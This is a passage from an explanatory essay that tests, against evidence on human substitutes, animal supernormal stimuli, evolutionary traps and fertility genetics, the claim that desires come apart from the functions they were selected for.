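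Most people do refuse when asked, but they may just prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. If contact with reality were all that mattered, nearly all of them should have wanted to leave, but only 54% did. When he added that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, only 13% wanted to leave.

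Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the bias without reversing it. In his survey, 84% of students refused Nozick's original offer. He then described a stranger who had spent about half his life in the machine without knowing it, so neither option was more familiar. When asked what would be best for the stranger, 55% chose reality.

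So much of the resistance to the machine is status quo bias, but probably not all of it. The answers came from students asked about an imaginary device, and people who would refuse to enter a tank might accept a substitute that arrived gradually. Even so, the answers count against the idea that nearly everybody would take a good enough substitute.

### Why sweets but not children?

The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, scores modern people out of 10 on how strongly they still pursue seven goals that would have helped their ancestors reproduce, such as safety, status and parenting. The scores, which dynomight admits are made up, average 8.2. Friendship gets only 6, partly because television can stand in for company.

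A reader commenting on the post says most people would happily eat a calorie-free snack that tasted like M&Ms. Society also accepts a pill that allows sex without children. But the idea of raising a fake child, or taking a pill that gives the joys of parenthood, horrifies people. The reader guesses that humans have evolved a general aversion to substitutes for the things that matter most. These remarks are an impression rather than a survey finding, though many people would probably share it.

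People may resist substitutes for children just because the available ones are bad. A doll doesn't learn to talk or come home from school. If so, resistance should fade as imitations improve. Quality clearly matters with sweeteners. In one trial that Čad and colleagues review, tasters liked sugar and a sucralose blend better than blends containing stevia. Quality seems to matter with the experience machine too. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences.

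Another possibility is that parents want an actual child to exist and do well, not only the feelings that come with having one. In that case, even a perfect imitation would fail if they knew it was one. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found a similar effect in conversation in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*. Messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but the effect weakened when recipients learned that an AI had written them. The words were the same, so their quality can't explain the difference.

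Adoption helps to distinguish these explanations from a general aversion. An adopted child fully satisfies the desire to be a parent but usually carries none of the parents' genes, so adoption counts as a substitute here. If people had evolved a defence of reproduction itself, adoption should trigger it, yet hardly anyone finds adoption horrifying. Only about 2% of American children are adopted, but few children are available, and the process is slow and often expensive.

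Resistance to substitutes therefore seems to depend on what people want, and not only on how good the substitute is. People readily accept substitutes for desires that a sensation can satisfy, such as the desire for sweetness, if the sensation is good enough. They are slower to accept them when they want something to be true of the world, such as that a friend really likes them. This resistance protects what people actually want, which may not be what the desire was selected for. It may also be weaker than it looks, since De Brigard's students were fairly willing to stay in an illusion when they imagined they were already living in one.

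### The verdict on "every time"

The claim that nearly everybody takes nearly every substitute is false. Large numbers of people refuse some substitutes, give up others, or pay for drugs that make them want less. A weaker claim, that each of these technologies finds a great many users, is roughly true of the cheap, legal ones. But it is much less striking, partly because people tend to remember products that succeeded.

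Only contraception and ultra-processed food come close to meeting all three conditions. But contraception explains only part of the fall in births, and ultra-processed food harms people mainly by supplying too much of what the desire was selected to obtain. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that AI companions are only a few years old and that better substitutes will overcome the remaining resistance. That may happen, but so far it is only a prediction about future technology.

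| Technology | Uptake | Effect on the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed food | Over half of calories in the US and Britain | Too much energy; depends on which products people eat |
| Calorie-free sweeteners | 41% of US adults in 2009–2012 surveys | Slightly less energy, usually on purpose |
| Contraception | About two-thirds of married women of childbearing age worldwide | Fewer births, though easier access explains well under half of the fall |
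| Pornography | 46% of US men and 16% of US women aged 18–39 in a given week | No clear causal effect on sex or partnership |
| AI companions | 72% of US teenagers have tried one | Long-term effect on friendship unknown |
| Heroin | About 2% of Americans have tried it | Severe for the roughly one in four who become dependent |
| Experience machine | Hypothetical; 16% of Weijers's students accepted Nozick's offer | Would be total |
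| Adoption | About 2% of US children | Usually no genetic descendants, though the desire is satisfied |
| GLP-1 drugs (weaken a desire) | 12% of US adults in late 2025 | Brings energy intake closer to need |

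## Do other animals show the same pattern?

Advertising, fashion and deliberate planning all affect which substitutes people accept, so we can't tell from humans whether a desire would stop serving its function without these influences. Other animals have no advertising and presumably don't reflect on why they like things. Yet many respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one their response evolved for, and some die as a result.

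### Giant eggs and striped rods

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied these responses by building models of natural objects and changing one feature at a time. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), he describes offering an oystercatcher (a wading bird) a choice between an egg the size of its own, a larger gull's egg and a dummy twice as long as the gull's egg. The bird usually chose the dummy, though it was far too big to incubate. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their normal three.

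A preference for large eggs is probably useful within the natural range of sizes. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, cites evidence that gull chicks from larger eggs hatch in better condition. No oystercatcher can lay a giant egg, so a preference for one did the birds no harm until Tinbergen gave them artificial ones.

Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs and replaced real eggs with them in a Dutch gull colony. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls ignored flat eggs but went to great lengths to retrieve big ones, even square ones with rounded corners. The summary says that colour made no difference to the gulls, but Ross-Smith lists both colour and size among the features of eggs that produce supernormal responses in birds.

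Gull chicks are the best-known example. They peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to make the parent regurgitate food. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip, though the rod looked very little like a gull.

Ross-Smith repeated the test with a closely related species. Chicks pecked a flat model of an adult's head 10.4 times in 30 seconds and the rod 20.9 times. She then gave the head one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes raised the score to 17.1 and a red bill to 13.9, while a longer or thinner bill made little difference. The four increases add up to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the head and the rod. The chicks therefore seem to add up their responses to separate features instead of comparing what they see with a complete picture of a parent.

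In a second experiment, Ross-Smith made models that each had all but one of the rod's features. This time the ordinary head got 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, which is not a significant difference. She suggests that seeing so many attractive models had made the chicks peck more at everything.

The chicks' preferences also had limits. They pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick, and less once the thickness reached 10 mm. A preference can therefore peak outside the range an animal normally meets, then decline as the stimulus becomes more extreme.

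It is still unclear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. But when Ross-Smith showed chicks a model of a head from below, they pecked at it no more than at the side view. She found some evidence that the rod appeals to an inborn taste for food such as worms, but could not rule out an accident of the chicks' nervous system. Such accidental preferences do seem to exist. Female least auklets, for example, prefer males with crests, although males of their species don't have any.

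### How the gull story changed

Tinbergen also became famous for reporting that herring gull chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours, but his original data showed something else. Machteld (2013), a biologist who studied under Carel ten Cate at Leiden, writes that Tinbergen left his data sheets behind when he moved to Oxford. Ten Cate compared them with Tinbergen's publications and found that the published accounts differed more and more from the data over the years.

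In the original experiment, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. He eventually wrote as though he had shown every model equally often, but he never ran that experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran it with replicas of his models. The chicks pecked most at red when all the models appeared equally often, but not when the red model appeared more often, because they grew tired of it.

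So Tinbergen guessed correctly, although his data did not show it. The problem is with the data on the natural red spot, not the striped rod, so it doesn't undermine the supernormal effect. But Tinbergen and Perdeck never tested that effect statistically, which makes Ross-Smith's replication valuable.

### When the wrong choice is costly

A chick that pecks at a rod for half a minute loses very little. Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman introduced the term "evolutionary trap" in 2002 for cases where the harm is serious. The environment changes suddenly, and a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one, even though a better option is available. When the choice is where to live or breed, biologists usually call this an ecological trap.

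Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih (2013) distinguish three ways a trap can form. A bad option may become more attractive, an attractive option may become worse, or both may happen. Only the first and third involve anything like a supernormal stimulus. In the second, the animal sees what its ancestors saw, but choosing it now has worse consequences.

The most famous trap involves an Australian jewel beetle. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, found males trying to mate with short brown beer bottles (stubbies). They suggest that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from its small bumps, which resembles the reflection from a female's pitted wing cases. Females are larger than males and can't fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, so a flying male looks for something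 big, brown and shiny on the ground.

KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes the one test that Gwynne and Rentz ran. They put four bottles on open ground, and within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. These observations are good evidence of a strong attraction, but they come from a handful of males and don't show how many matings the bottles prevented or whether the beetle population fell as a result.

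Biologists have measured the harm better in other insects. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* (2025) tested a North American butterfly that lays its eggs on plants of the mustard family. Females also lay on garlic mustard, an invasive relative of those plants, and sometimes prefer it. Their caterpillars avoid eating it if they have a choice, and can't survive on it. Nobody yet knows whether this is reducing the butterfly's numbers. Some aquatic insects similarly lay their eggs on roads and buildings, where the eggs die. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* explains that these surfaces attract the insects by reflecting polarised light more strongly than streams do.

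### Snakes, lizards and cuckoos

The response may change after a trap has formed, because animals that avoid the trap leave more offspring. In 1935 the Australian sugar industry brought cane toads to Queensland to eat beetles. The toads are poisonous, and native predators that were used to eating frogs began to die after eating the toads.

Red-bellied blacksnakes were among the victims, but *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that after toads arrived, the snakes became less likely to try to eat one, less affected by the poison, and less able to swallow a toad big enough to kill them. The last change protects even a snake that still wants to eat toads, so selection can reduce the harm from a desire without weakening the desire.

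In 2006, Ben Phillips and Richard Shine compared the snakes' appetite for toads and resistance to their poison in places with and without toads. They did not follow one population over time, so they had to consider whether the snakes had learned to avoid toads. In the laboratory, they failed to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey, and repeated small doses of poison did not make snakes more resistant. They concluded that the snakes had evolved in fewer than 23 generations.

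One large monitor lizard has done much worse than the blacksnakes. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) counted that lizard and another monitor species at 45 sites that toads had reached at different times. The first species collapsed when toads arrived and had not recovered at most sites, including some where toads had been present for 80 years. The other was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had other things to eat. The first species had as long to adapt as the blacksnakes, so time alone doesn't guarantee recovery.

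Cuckoos set a different kind of trap by laying their eggs in other birds' nests and leaving the hosts to raise the chicks. Some hosts have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong. In central Japan, cuckoos began to use the nests of azure-winged magpies only in the second half of the twentieth century. Hiroshi Nakamura and his colleagues found that magpies were rejecting the eggs within about twenty years, which is probably ten magpie generations or fewer.

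Michael Brooke, Nicholas Davies and David Noble (1998) found that reed warblers at an English site rejected model cuckoo eggs at 75% of nests in the mid-1980s but at only 25% in 1997, after cuckoos had become rarer there. They calculated that this decline was too fast for genetic change alone, so some of it may have been flexible behaviour. The warblers had probably become more tolerant of odd eggs because they had less reason to expect a cuckoo.

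Hosts that fail to reject the egg usually go on to feed the chick. Ross-Smith cites research suggesting that the chick's large, colourful mouth and intense calls stimulate the host more than those of its own young. But in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), barn swallow parents, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, did not bring more food when played cuckoo chicks' calls, and the males brought less.

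### Butterflies that adapted and died out

Selection can also create a trap. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow that originally laid their eggs on a small native plant called *Collinsia*. Cattle ranchers then introduced a European plantain. The plantain provided food for much longer because it lives for years, whereas *Collinsia* is a short-lived annual (Cosmos, *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm*).

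In this case, the substitute did perform the original function. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* reports that no female preferred the plantain at first, though a few readily accepted it. Caterpillars on the plantain survived better than those on *Collinsia* from the start, so selection favoured females that liked the plantain. Researchers saw the preference spreading in the 1980s, and by 2005 the whole population depended on the plantain. These butterflies have one generation a year, so the observed part of the change took roughly twenty generations.

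The rancher died, and the cattle left in 2005. Grass then grew up and shaded the plantain, which made it too cold for the caterpillars, and the butterfly population soon died out. *Collinsia* grew in drier places that the grass did not affect, so the butterflies could have survived if some had still used it.

Singer and Parmesan found no butterflies there from 2008 to 2012, although the grass had quickly thinned out and both plants were suitable again. The population that had adapted to the plantain was gone, and the butterflies that recolonised the meadow from elsewhere in 2013 and 2014 fed only on *Collinsia*.

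In a 1993 paper that Cosmos quotes, Singer and Parmesan had warned that insects which adapt to human practices risk depending on them, because those practices can change even faster than the insects evolve. In Nevada, selection had kept the butterflies' preference closely matched to what helped their offspring, but it could not adapt them to a change that hadn't happened yet.

### What decides whether a population recovers

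For selection to correct a response, some animals must already respond differently, or a useful mutation must appear in time, and offspring must inherit the difference. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* gives the example of a chemical that kills every animal without a particular mutation. A population exposed to it can therefore adapt genetically and still shrink enormously.

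A larger population is more likely to have enough animals with the mutation to recover. Suppose one animal in a thousand has it. In a population of 10,000, about ten survive, and if they double in number each generation, they will be back to 10,000 after ten generations. In a population of 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that no animal has the mutation. Even if one does, an accident could kill it, or it might not find a mate.

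The severity of the change matters just as much. Suppose instead that in each generation the chemical kills only half of the vulnerable animals, and that both groups would otherwise double. The vulnerable animals replace themselves, while the resistant ones double. Ten resistant animals among 10,000 become about as numerous as the vulnerable ones after ten generations, and the population never shrinks. This calculation ignores crowding and assumes that offspring always take after their parents. Even so, the same mutation rescues the population in both cases, and the population comes close to extinction only in the first.

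Animals can escape some traps faster by learning. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* finds that fish from places with cane toads are better at learning to avoid danger than fish from places without them. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that an animal cannot learn from a choice it makes only once in its life. An animal also cannot learn from a mistake that kills it.

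*Trapped by habitat choice*, which describes an evolution experiment that produced a trap, argues that traps last longest when genes fix the preference directly. If young animals instead come to prefer wherever they grew up, a few that end up in a better place by accident can pass on a preference for it, because their offspring will grow up there.

These cases support the claim that substitutes decouple desires from the functions they were selected for, and show that this doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human psychology. They give much less support to the claim that the gap between desire and function keeps widening. The gap narrowed in the blacksnakes, stayed open for decades in the monitor lizards, and didn't appear in the checkerspots until the cattle left.

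### What humans add

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) that animals encounter such stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, whereas people make their own. Even the rats that starved while stimulating their own brains needed someone to implant the electrodes. Cuckoos are an exception, because natural selection can exaggerate the traits that make hosts feed a cuckoo chick. But cuckoos' imitation improves only over generations, and their hosts evolve too.

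Beer bottles attract male beetles by accident, and breweries have no financial reason to make them more attractive to beetles. Food companies, however, test different recipes and sell the ones people like most. This makes the human case worse in one respect, because the substitutes improve much faster than any cue an animal is likely to meet by accident.

People can also recognise when something is a substitute. Barrett thinks this ability is our best defence, and that understanding supernormal stimuli can help people control themselves. The beetle apparently mistakes a bottle for a female, whereas a couple using contraception know they are preventing a birth and usually want to. The animal cases are therefore a closer parallel to overeating than to contraception.

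People also evolve much more slowly. The blacksnakes adapted in at most 23 generations, which would take humans about six hundred years. The contraceptive pill has been on sale for fewer than three human generations.

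## Does continued selection repair the link between desire and function?

Some people argue that natural selection has already begun to respond to contraception. Once couples can have sex without having children, a strong desire for sex no longer leads to many descendants, but a strong desire for children still does. In a comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Shoshannah Tekofsky argues that in a few generations everyone alive will descend from people who wanted children, whatever their sex drive, so selection will now act directly on the desire for children. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, which counts human evolution as a success for the selecting process, calls natural selection "error correcting" and suggests that people may come to love having children more than they enjoy sex.

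If this is right, the gap between desire and reproduction should widen for a while after a new substitute arrives and then close again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to keep widening. Which prediction is right depends largely on how fast selection works compared with the other things that affect births.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation with the equation

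$$R=h^2S.$$

$S$ is the parents' average for the trait, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for their whole generation. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. $R$ is the change in the average from the parents' generation to the next. If a farmer breeds only from sheep that weigh 10 kg more than the flock's average, and the heritability of weight is 0.3, the lambs should grow up to weigh 3 kg more than that average.

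Nobody chooses which people will breed, but large families still contribute more children than small ones. Suppose that out of ten women, three have no children, one has one, four have two, one has three and one has four. They average 1.6 children each. Seven of their 16 children come from the two largest families, and the average child has a mother with about 2.6 children. $S$, the difference between these two averages, is therefore about 1. When the trait is family size itself, $S$ always equals the variance divided by the mean.

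A population with a mean of 1.6 children and a standard deviation of 1.3 has a variance of 1.69, so $S$ is 1.06. With an assumed low heritability of 0.1, the first generation gains about 0.11 children. If the variance stays the same and nothing else changes, the mean passes the replacement level of 2.1 in the sixth generation, after nearly two centuries. The last column of the table shows what happens if cultural change also lowers family size by 0.1 children in every generation.

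| Generation | Selection alone | Selection and cultural decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 1.63 |

Even this slow decline cancels nearly all the gain, and the mean could never rise above 1.69 while the decline continued. World fertility has fallen by 2.6 births in about two generations, so 0.1 is a very modest assumption.

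Selection is just as strong in the last column as in the other one, but the birth rate doesn't show it. After six generations, the inherited tendency towards larger families has risen by about 0.6 children, and the mean would jump to about 2.2 if the culture returned to its starting point. So a flat or falling birth rate is not evidence that selection has stopped.

### How strongly do children inherit family size?

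Most published estimates of heritability are higher than 0.1. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2018), Collins and Page review twin and family studies from modern societies and put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.4. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had. A child gets only half its genes from its mother, so he doubled this to estimate a heritability of about 0.4. Joseph Rodgers and Debby Doughty later reported a median of 0.33 for Americans. They also found heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for how many children people desired, considered ideal or expected to have, and these measures are closer to what Tekofsky's argument needs.

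The heritability of fertility seems to have been near zero in older populations. Among Danish twins born from 1870 onwards, Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues found almost no genetic influence on women's fertility before birth rates began to fall, and a heritability as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall. Selection tends to reduce genetic variation in anything that strongly affects reproduction, because the less fertile variants disappear. Collins and Page suggest that changes such as better contraception made other genetic differences affect fertility. A woman who was indifferent to children might once have had as many as her neighbours, but now she can have none. New technology may therefore have created the heritable differences in fertility that selection needs in order to adapt people to that technology.

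Direct comparisons of parents and children give weaker results. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers and daughters in the British upper classes. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* finds a positive but usually small link. A heritability of 0.3 would produce a mother-daughter correlation of about 0.15 if genes were the only source of resemblance, but some of the resemblance must come from upbringing. Twin studies can also overestimate what parents pass on, for instance if identical twins influence each other's decisions.

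The link between parents' and children's family sizes is not necessarily growing either. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after allowing for social background, the link was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. Studies elsewhere mostly found that it strengthened or held steady. A heritability of 0.1 is therefore cautious but not absurd, and there is no reason to expect it to stay fixed for six generations.

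People with large families also have more grandchildren, as Goodman and colleagues found in Sweden. Collins and Page cite another study, by Brendan Zietsch and colleagues, which found that the genetic influences on people's number of children and number of grandchildren were identical.

### What selection is changing now

Geneticists can also look for selection directly. They add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait, and check whether people with high scores have more or fewer children.

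Many of the results concern education. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, compared genetic scores for educational attainment with the family records of 109,120 Icelanders. Each additional standard deviation in score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women also had their first child about seven months later per standard deviation, and this delay accounted for nearly all of the difference in family size. The population's average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade, a rate of one standard deviation per thousand years, although Kong and colleagues think the full set of relevant variants may be changing two to three times as fast. Among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, similar selection was equivalent to about six weeks less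 schooling per generation, which is tiny compared with the actual increase in schooling.

These scores don't measure how much anyone wants children. They explain less than 4% of the variation in Icelanders' education and predict family size even among people with the same amount of schooling. Kong and colleagues suggest that the scores partly capture a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards.

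Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The effect was concentrated among poorer people, younger parents, people with more sexual partners and people who did not live with a partner, and it reversed among older parents. They explain the pattern by noting that people who can earn more give up more income when they raise a child.

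Selection favours anything that raises the number of surviving children, which includes forgetting to use contraception as well as wanting children. Nearly half of all pregnancies are unintended, so selection could be favouring people who are bad at avoiding births as well as people who want them. That would strengthen the link between sex and reproduction without making people want children more. The effect would disappear if contraception became so reliable that nobody needed to remember it.

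The broadest search so far is *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023), which used data from 785,604 people of European ancestry and identified 43 places in the genome where variants affect how many children people have or whether they have any. Many of these are involved in reproductive biology, such as the timing of puberty and menopause, sex hormones and endometriosis. One variant has been under selection for thousands of years and still is. So selection on human reproduction hasn't stopped, but the evidence that it is strengthening the desire for children remains indirect and comes mainly from family studies like that of Rodgers and Doughty.

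### Forecasts of a recovery

Researchers have used heritability to forecast birth rates, with little success so far. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement level. American fertility then fell from about 1.9 births per woman in 2012 to about 1.6 in 2023, and fertility fell in most other rich countries too.

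Collins and Page made a more formal projection. The United Nations assumes that once a country's birth rate has finished falling, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation and a heritability of 0.3. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. This makes $S$ equal to 1, so their model adds 0.3 children per generation whatever the current birth rate. In their median projection, fertility at the end of the century is 2.46 in Europe and 2.21 worldwide, compared with 1.83 and 1.82 under the United Nations method. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 and is still growing.

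The world fertility rate had already dropped to about 2.2 by 2024, more than seventy years earlier than projected. Most of the recent fall came from causes outside the model, so it doesn't refute the idea that selection raises fertility, but it does show how easily those causes can outweigh selection. Collins and Page acknowledge that new shocks could delay a recovery, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people interact.

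*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models such shocks. Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) explains that people in the model inherit a preference for a large or a small family, but their behaviour also depends on the lifestyles they see around them. At the start, 80% prefer small families, yet the birth rate can stay high as long as nobody sets an example of a low-fertility lifestyle. Once such a lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and the birth rate falls. The minority who still prefer large families then have more children, who mostly inherit that preference, and the birth rate recovers.

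The recovery can fail if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing fast enough. A person whose ancestors resisted one lifestyle may adopt the next, so each new one can lower the birth rate again before selection has finished responding to the last. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a lasting gap between desire and function, but not for one that grows without limit. Collins and Page reply that a new lifestyle would have to differ in kind from the old ones to have this effect, because the descendants of people who had large families despite contraception, careers and wealth may not be very susceptible to similar influences.

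### Families that grow and children who leave

Selection can also work through culture. If a religious community encourages large families and most of the children stay, its way of life spreads even if its members are genetically no different from anyone else. This can happen much faster than genetic change.

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people mainly in the United States, have six or seven children per family on average, and about 85% of the children join the church as adults. At six children per family, each woman has three daughters, of whom about 2.5 stay. A population that multiplies by 2.5 every 27 years doubles in about twenty years, which is roughly what the Amish have done. At that rate, they would outnumber the present population of the United States in about two centuries. The Amish also restrict cars, television and the internet, so cultural selection among them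 favours people who decline much modern technology.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, explain why such growth may not last. Let $F_H$ be the number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has, and $p$ the probability that a daughter keeps the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

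$$p\times F_H<1.$$

The Amish are far above this threshold, but a group with smaller families may not be. Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters and other women have 0.33. Daughters born into the high-fertility group have an 80% chance of staying, and other daughters have a 25% chance of joining. These rates imply that about three-quarters of the population eventually belongs to the high-fertility group, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% each generation. If 82% of the group's daughters stayed, the population would grow. Mothers and daughters have similar family sizes in both cases, so we can't tell from that resemblance alone whether a population will grow or shrink.

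The other problem is that high-fertility groups don't keep their high birth rates. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between the early 1950s and the late 1980s in 48 mostly developing countries. In all but two countries, later generations had fewer children by age 30. In India, they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and births fell in every group. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

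Birth rates can fall even in strict religious communities. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel had about 7.5 births each in the early 2000s and now have fewer than seven. Quebec's devout Catholics were once famous for their large families, but the province's fertility rate fell from about four births per woman in the late 1950s to below two by the early 1970s. Whatever selection had occurred in Quebec over the previous three centuries did not prevent this. One small group could still keep its birth rate high and its children in the community, and a single such group would eventually be enough to raise the birth rate of the whole population. The Amish are the best candidate, though as their numbers grow they will find it harder to get farmland and to live apart from everyone else.

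### Burley's hypothesis

Selection may have acted against deliberate avoidance of childbirth long before modern contraception. In 1979 the biologist Nancy Burley proposed an explanation for why women usually can't tell when they are ovulating. Female chimpanzees develop conspicuous swellings around their most fertile days, but human ovulation has no obvious outward sign. Burley suggested that once our ancestors understood that sex leads to birth, women who could detect their fertile days sometimes avoided sex on those days because childbirth was painful and dangerous. In her account, these women left fewer descendants than women who couldn't tell, so awareness of ovulation declined.

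In this account, selection took away information that women would have used to avoid having children, rather than making them want more. The blacksnakes that became unable to swallow a large toad are a close parallel.

However, Burley's hypothesis is hard to test and has several rivals. Concealed ovulation may have encouraged men to stay with one partner throughout her cycle, or it may have discouraged them from killing infants that could have been their own. Birgitta Sillén-Tullberg and Anders Møller (1993) compared primate species and concluded that visible signs of ovulation had disappeared several times. Monkeys presumably don't try to avoid pregnancy, so Burley's explanation can't account for those cases. It might still explain why women are so unaware of when they are ovulating, which is a separate question from why men can't tell.

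If Burley was right, technology has reversed the change at little cost. Anyone can now buy an ovulation test at a pharmacy, or take the pill and not need one. Knowing when they ovulate can also help women conceive, which is why many buy the tests.

### When selection stops maintaining a goal

An early artificial-life simulation suggests that inherited goals can also decay. David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) simulated a world in which agents had to find plants and avoid predators. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The first rated the agent's situation as good or bad and stayed fixed for life, so it served as a set of inborn goals. The second chose actions, and the agent adjusted it during its life to get better ratings from the first. Agents died if they starved or were eaten, and those that gathered enough energy reproduced with mutations.

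The simulation did not reward good goals directly, but agents with useful goals learned to behave in ways that kept them alive. Populations that combined inherited goals with learning tended to last longest. Ackley and Littman then examined one long-lived population to see which genes could mutate without much harm. Early on, the genes for judging plants changed little, because an agent that did not value being near plants would fail to learn to approach them. Later, agents were born inclined to approach plants. Selection then preserved the genes for that behaviour more strictly, while the genes for the goal began to vary more freely.

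Selection preserves a goal only while it affects reproduction. If people's number of children came to depend entirely on whether they wanted children, selection would do little to preserve the desire for sex. Mutations that weakened the desire could accumulate, and it would eventually drift, whereas contraception has so far only separated it from reproduction. This drift would be extremely slow in a population of billions, where chance alone hardly changes gene frequencies. People also have sex partly to keep relationships together, which may help them raise children, so selection would probably continue to preserve some of the desire. The simulation used simple agents and small populations, and shows only that such decay can happen.

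### How long would a repair take?

Over years or decades, technology can widen the gap between desire and function, and genetic change can do almost nothing to close it. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that women in Europe and the United States had their first child increasingly late during the second half of the twentieth century, even though selection strongly favours having children early. Kong and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference in speed. They extrapolate that the selection they found could lower average IQ by about 0.3 points a decade, but measured scores rose by about 3 points a decade between 1932 and 1978. The 0.3-point estimate depends on assumptions about genetic variants that nobody has yet identified.

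Selection may or may not repair the link over several generations. A group like the Amish could become a large part of a country's population within two centuries, and genetic selection could raise the average birth rate back to replacement in about the same time, as in the worked example. Both require people to keep having large families despite whatever new technologies and ways of life appear in the meantime. Since 1800, technologies and ways of life have never stayed the same for even fifty years.

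If conditions stabilised for many centuries, selection would probably close much of the gap in births. Very low fertility is the easiest failure for it to correct, because people who don't have children pass on none of their genes. Selection has much less power over substitutes that hardly affect reproduction. Someone who drinks diet cola, or becomes obese at 55 after raising three children, loses little or no reproductive fitness, so selection may never repair the link between sweetness and nourishment. Even a population that loved children above everything else would be pursuing a proxy, because children without their parents' DNA could satisfy that desire.

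Selection can therefore keep the gap between desire and function from always widening, but it won't necessarily close the gap while new inventions arrive every few years. Selection needs several generations to respond to each one, and a new substitute can spread around the world in less than one generation.

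## By what standard have humans departed from what they were selected for?

A British couple have two children, decide that is enough, and use contraception for the next twenty years. British women now average about 1.4 children, so this couple are passing on more of their genes than most of their neighbours. They could probably have raised five, so they are also passing on far fewer than they might. Whether they have departed from what selection favoured depends on the comparison, and the people who argue about this question use at least four yardsticks:

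1. A person's relative genetic contribution, meaning the share of the next generation's genes that comes from that person and the relatives they help.
2. The total number of humans.
3. The specific traits that selection favoured, such as caring for one's children, and whether people still have them.
4. The sub-goals that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as safety and status, and how hard people still pursue them.

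### The sperm bank test

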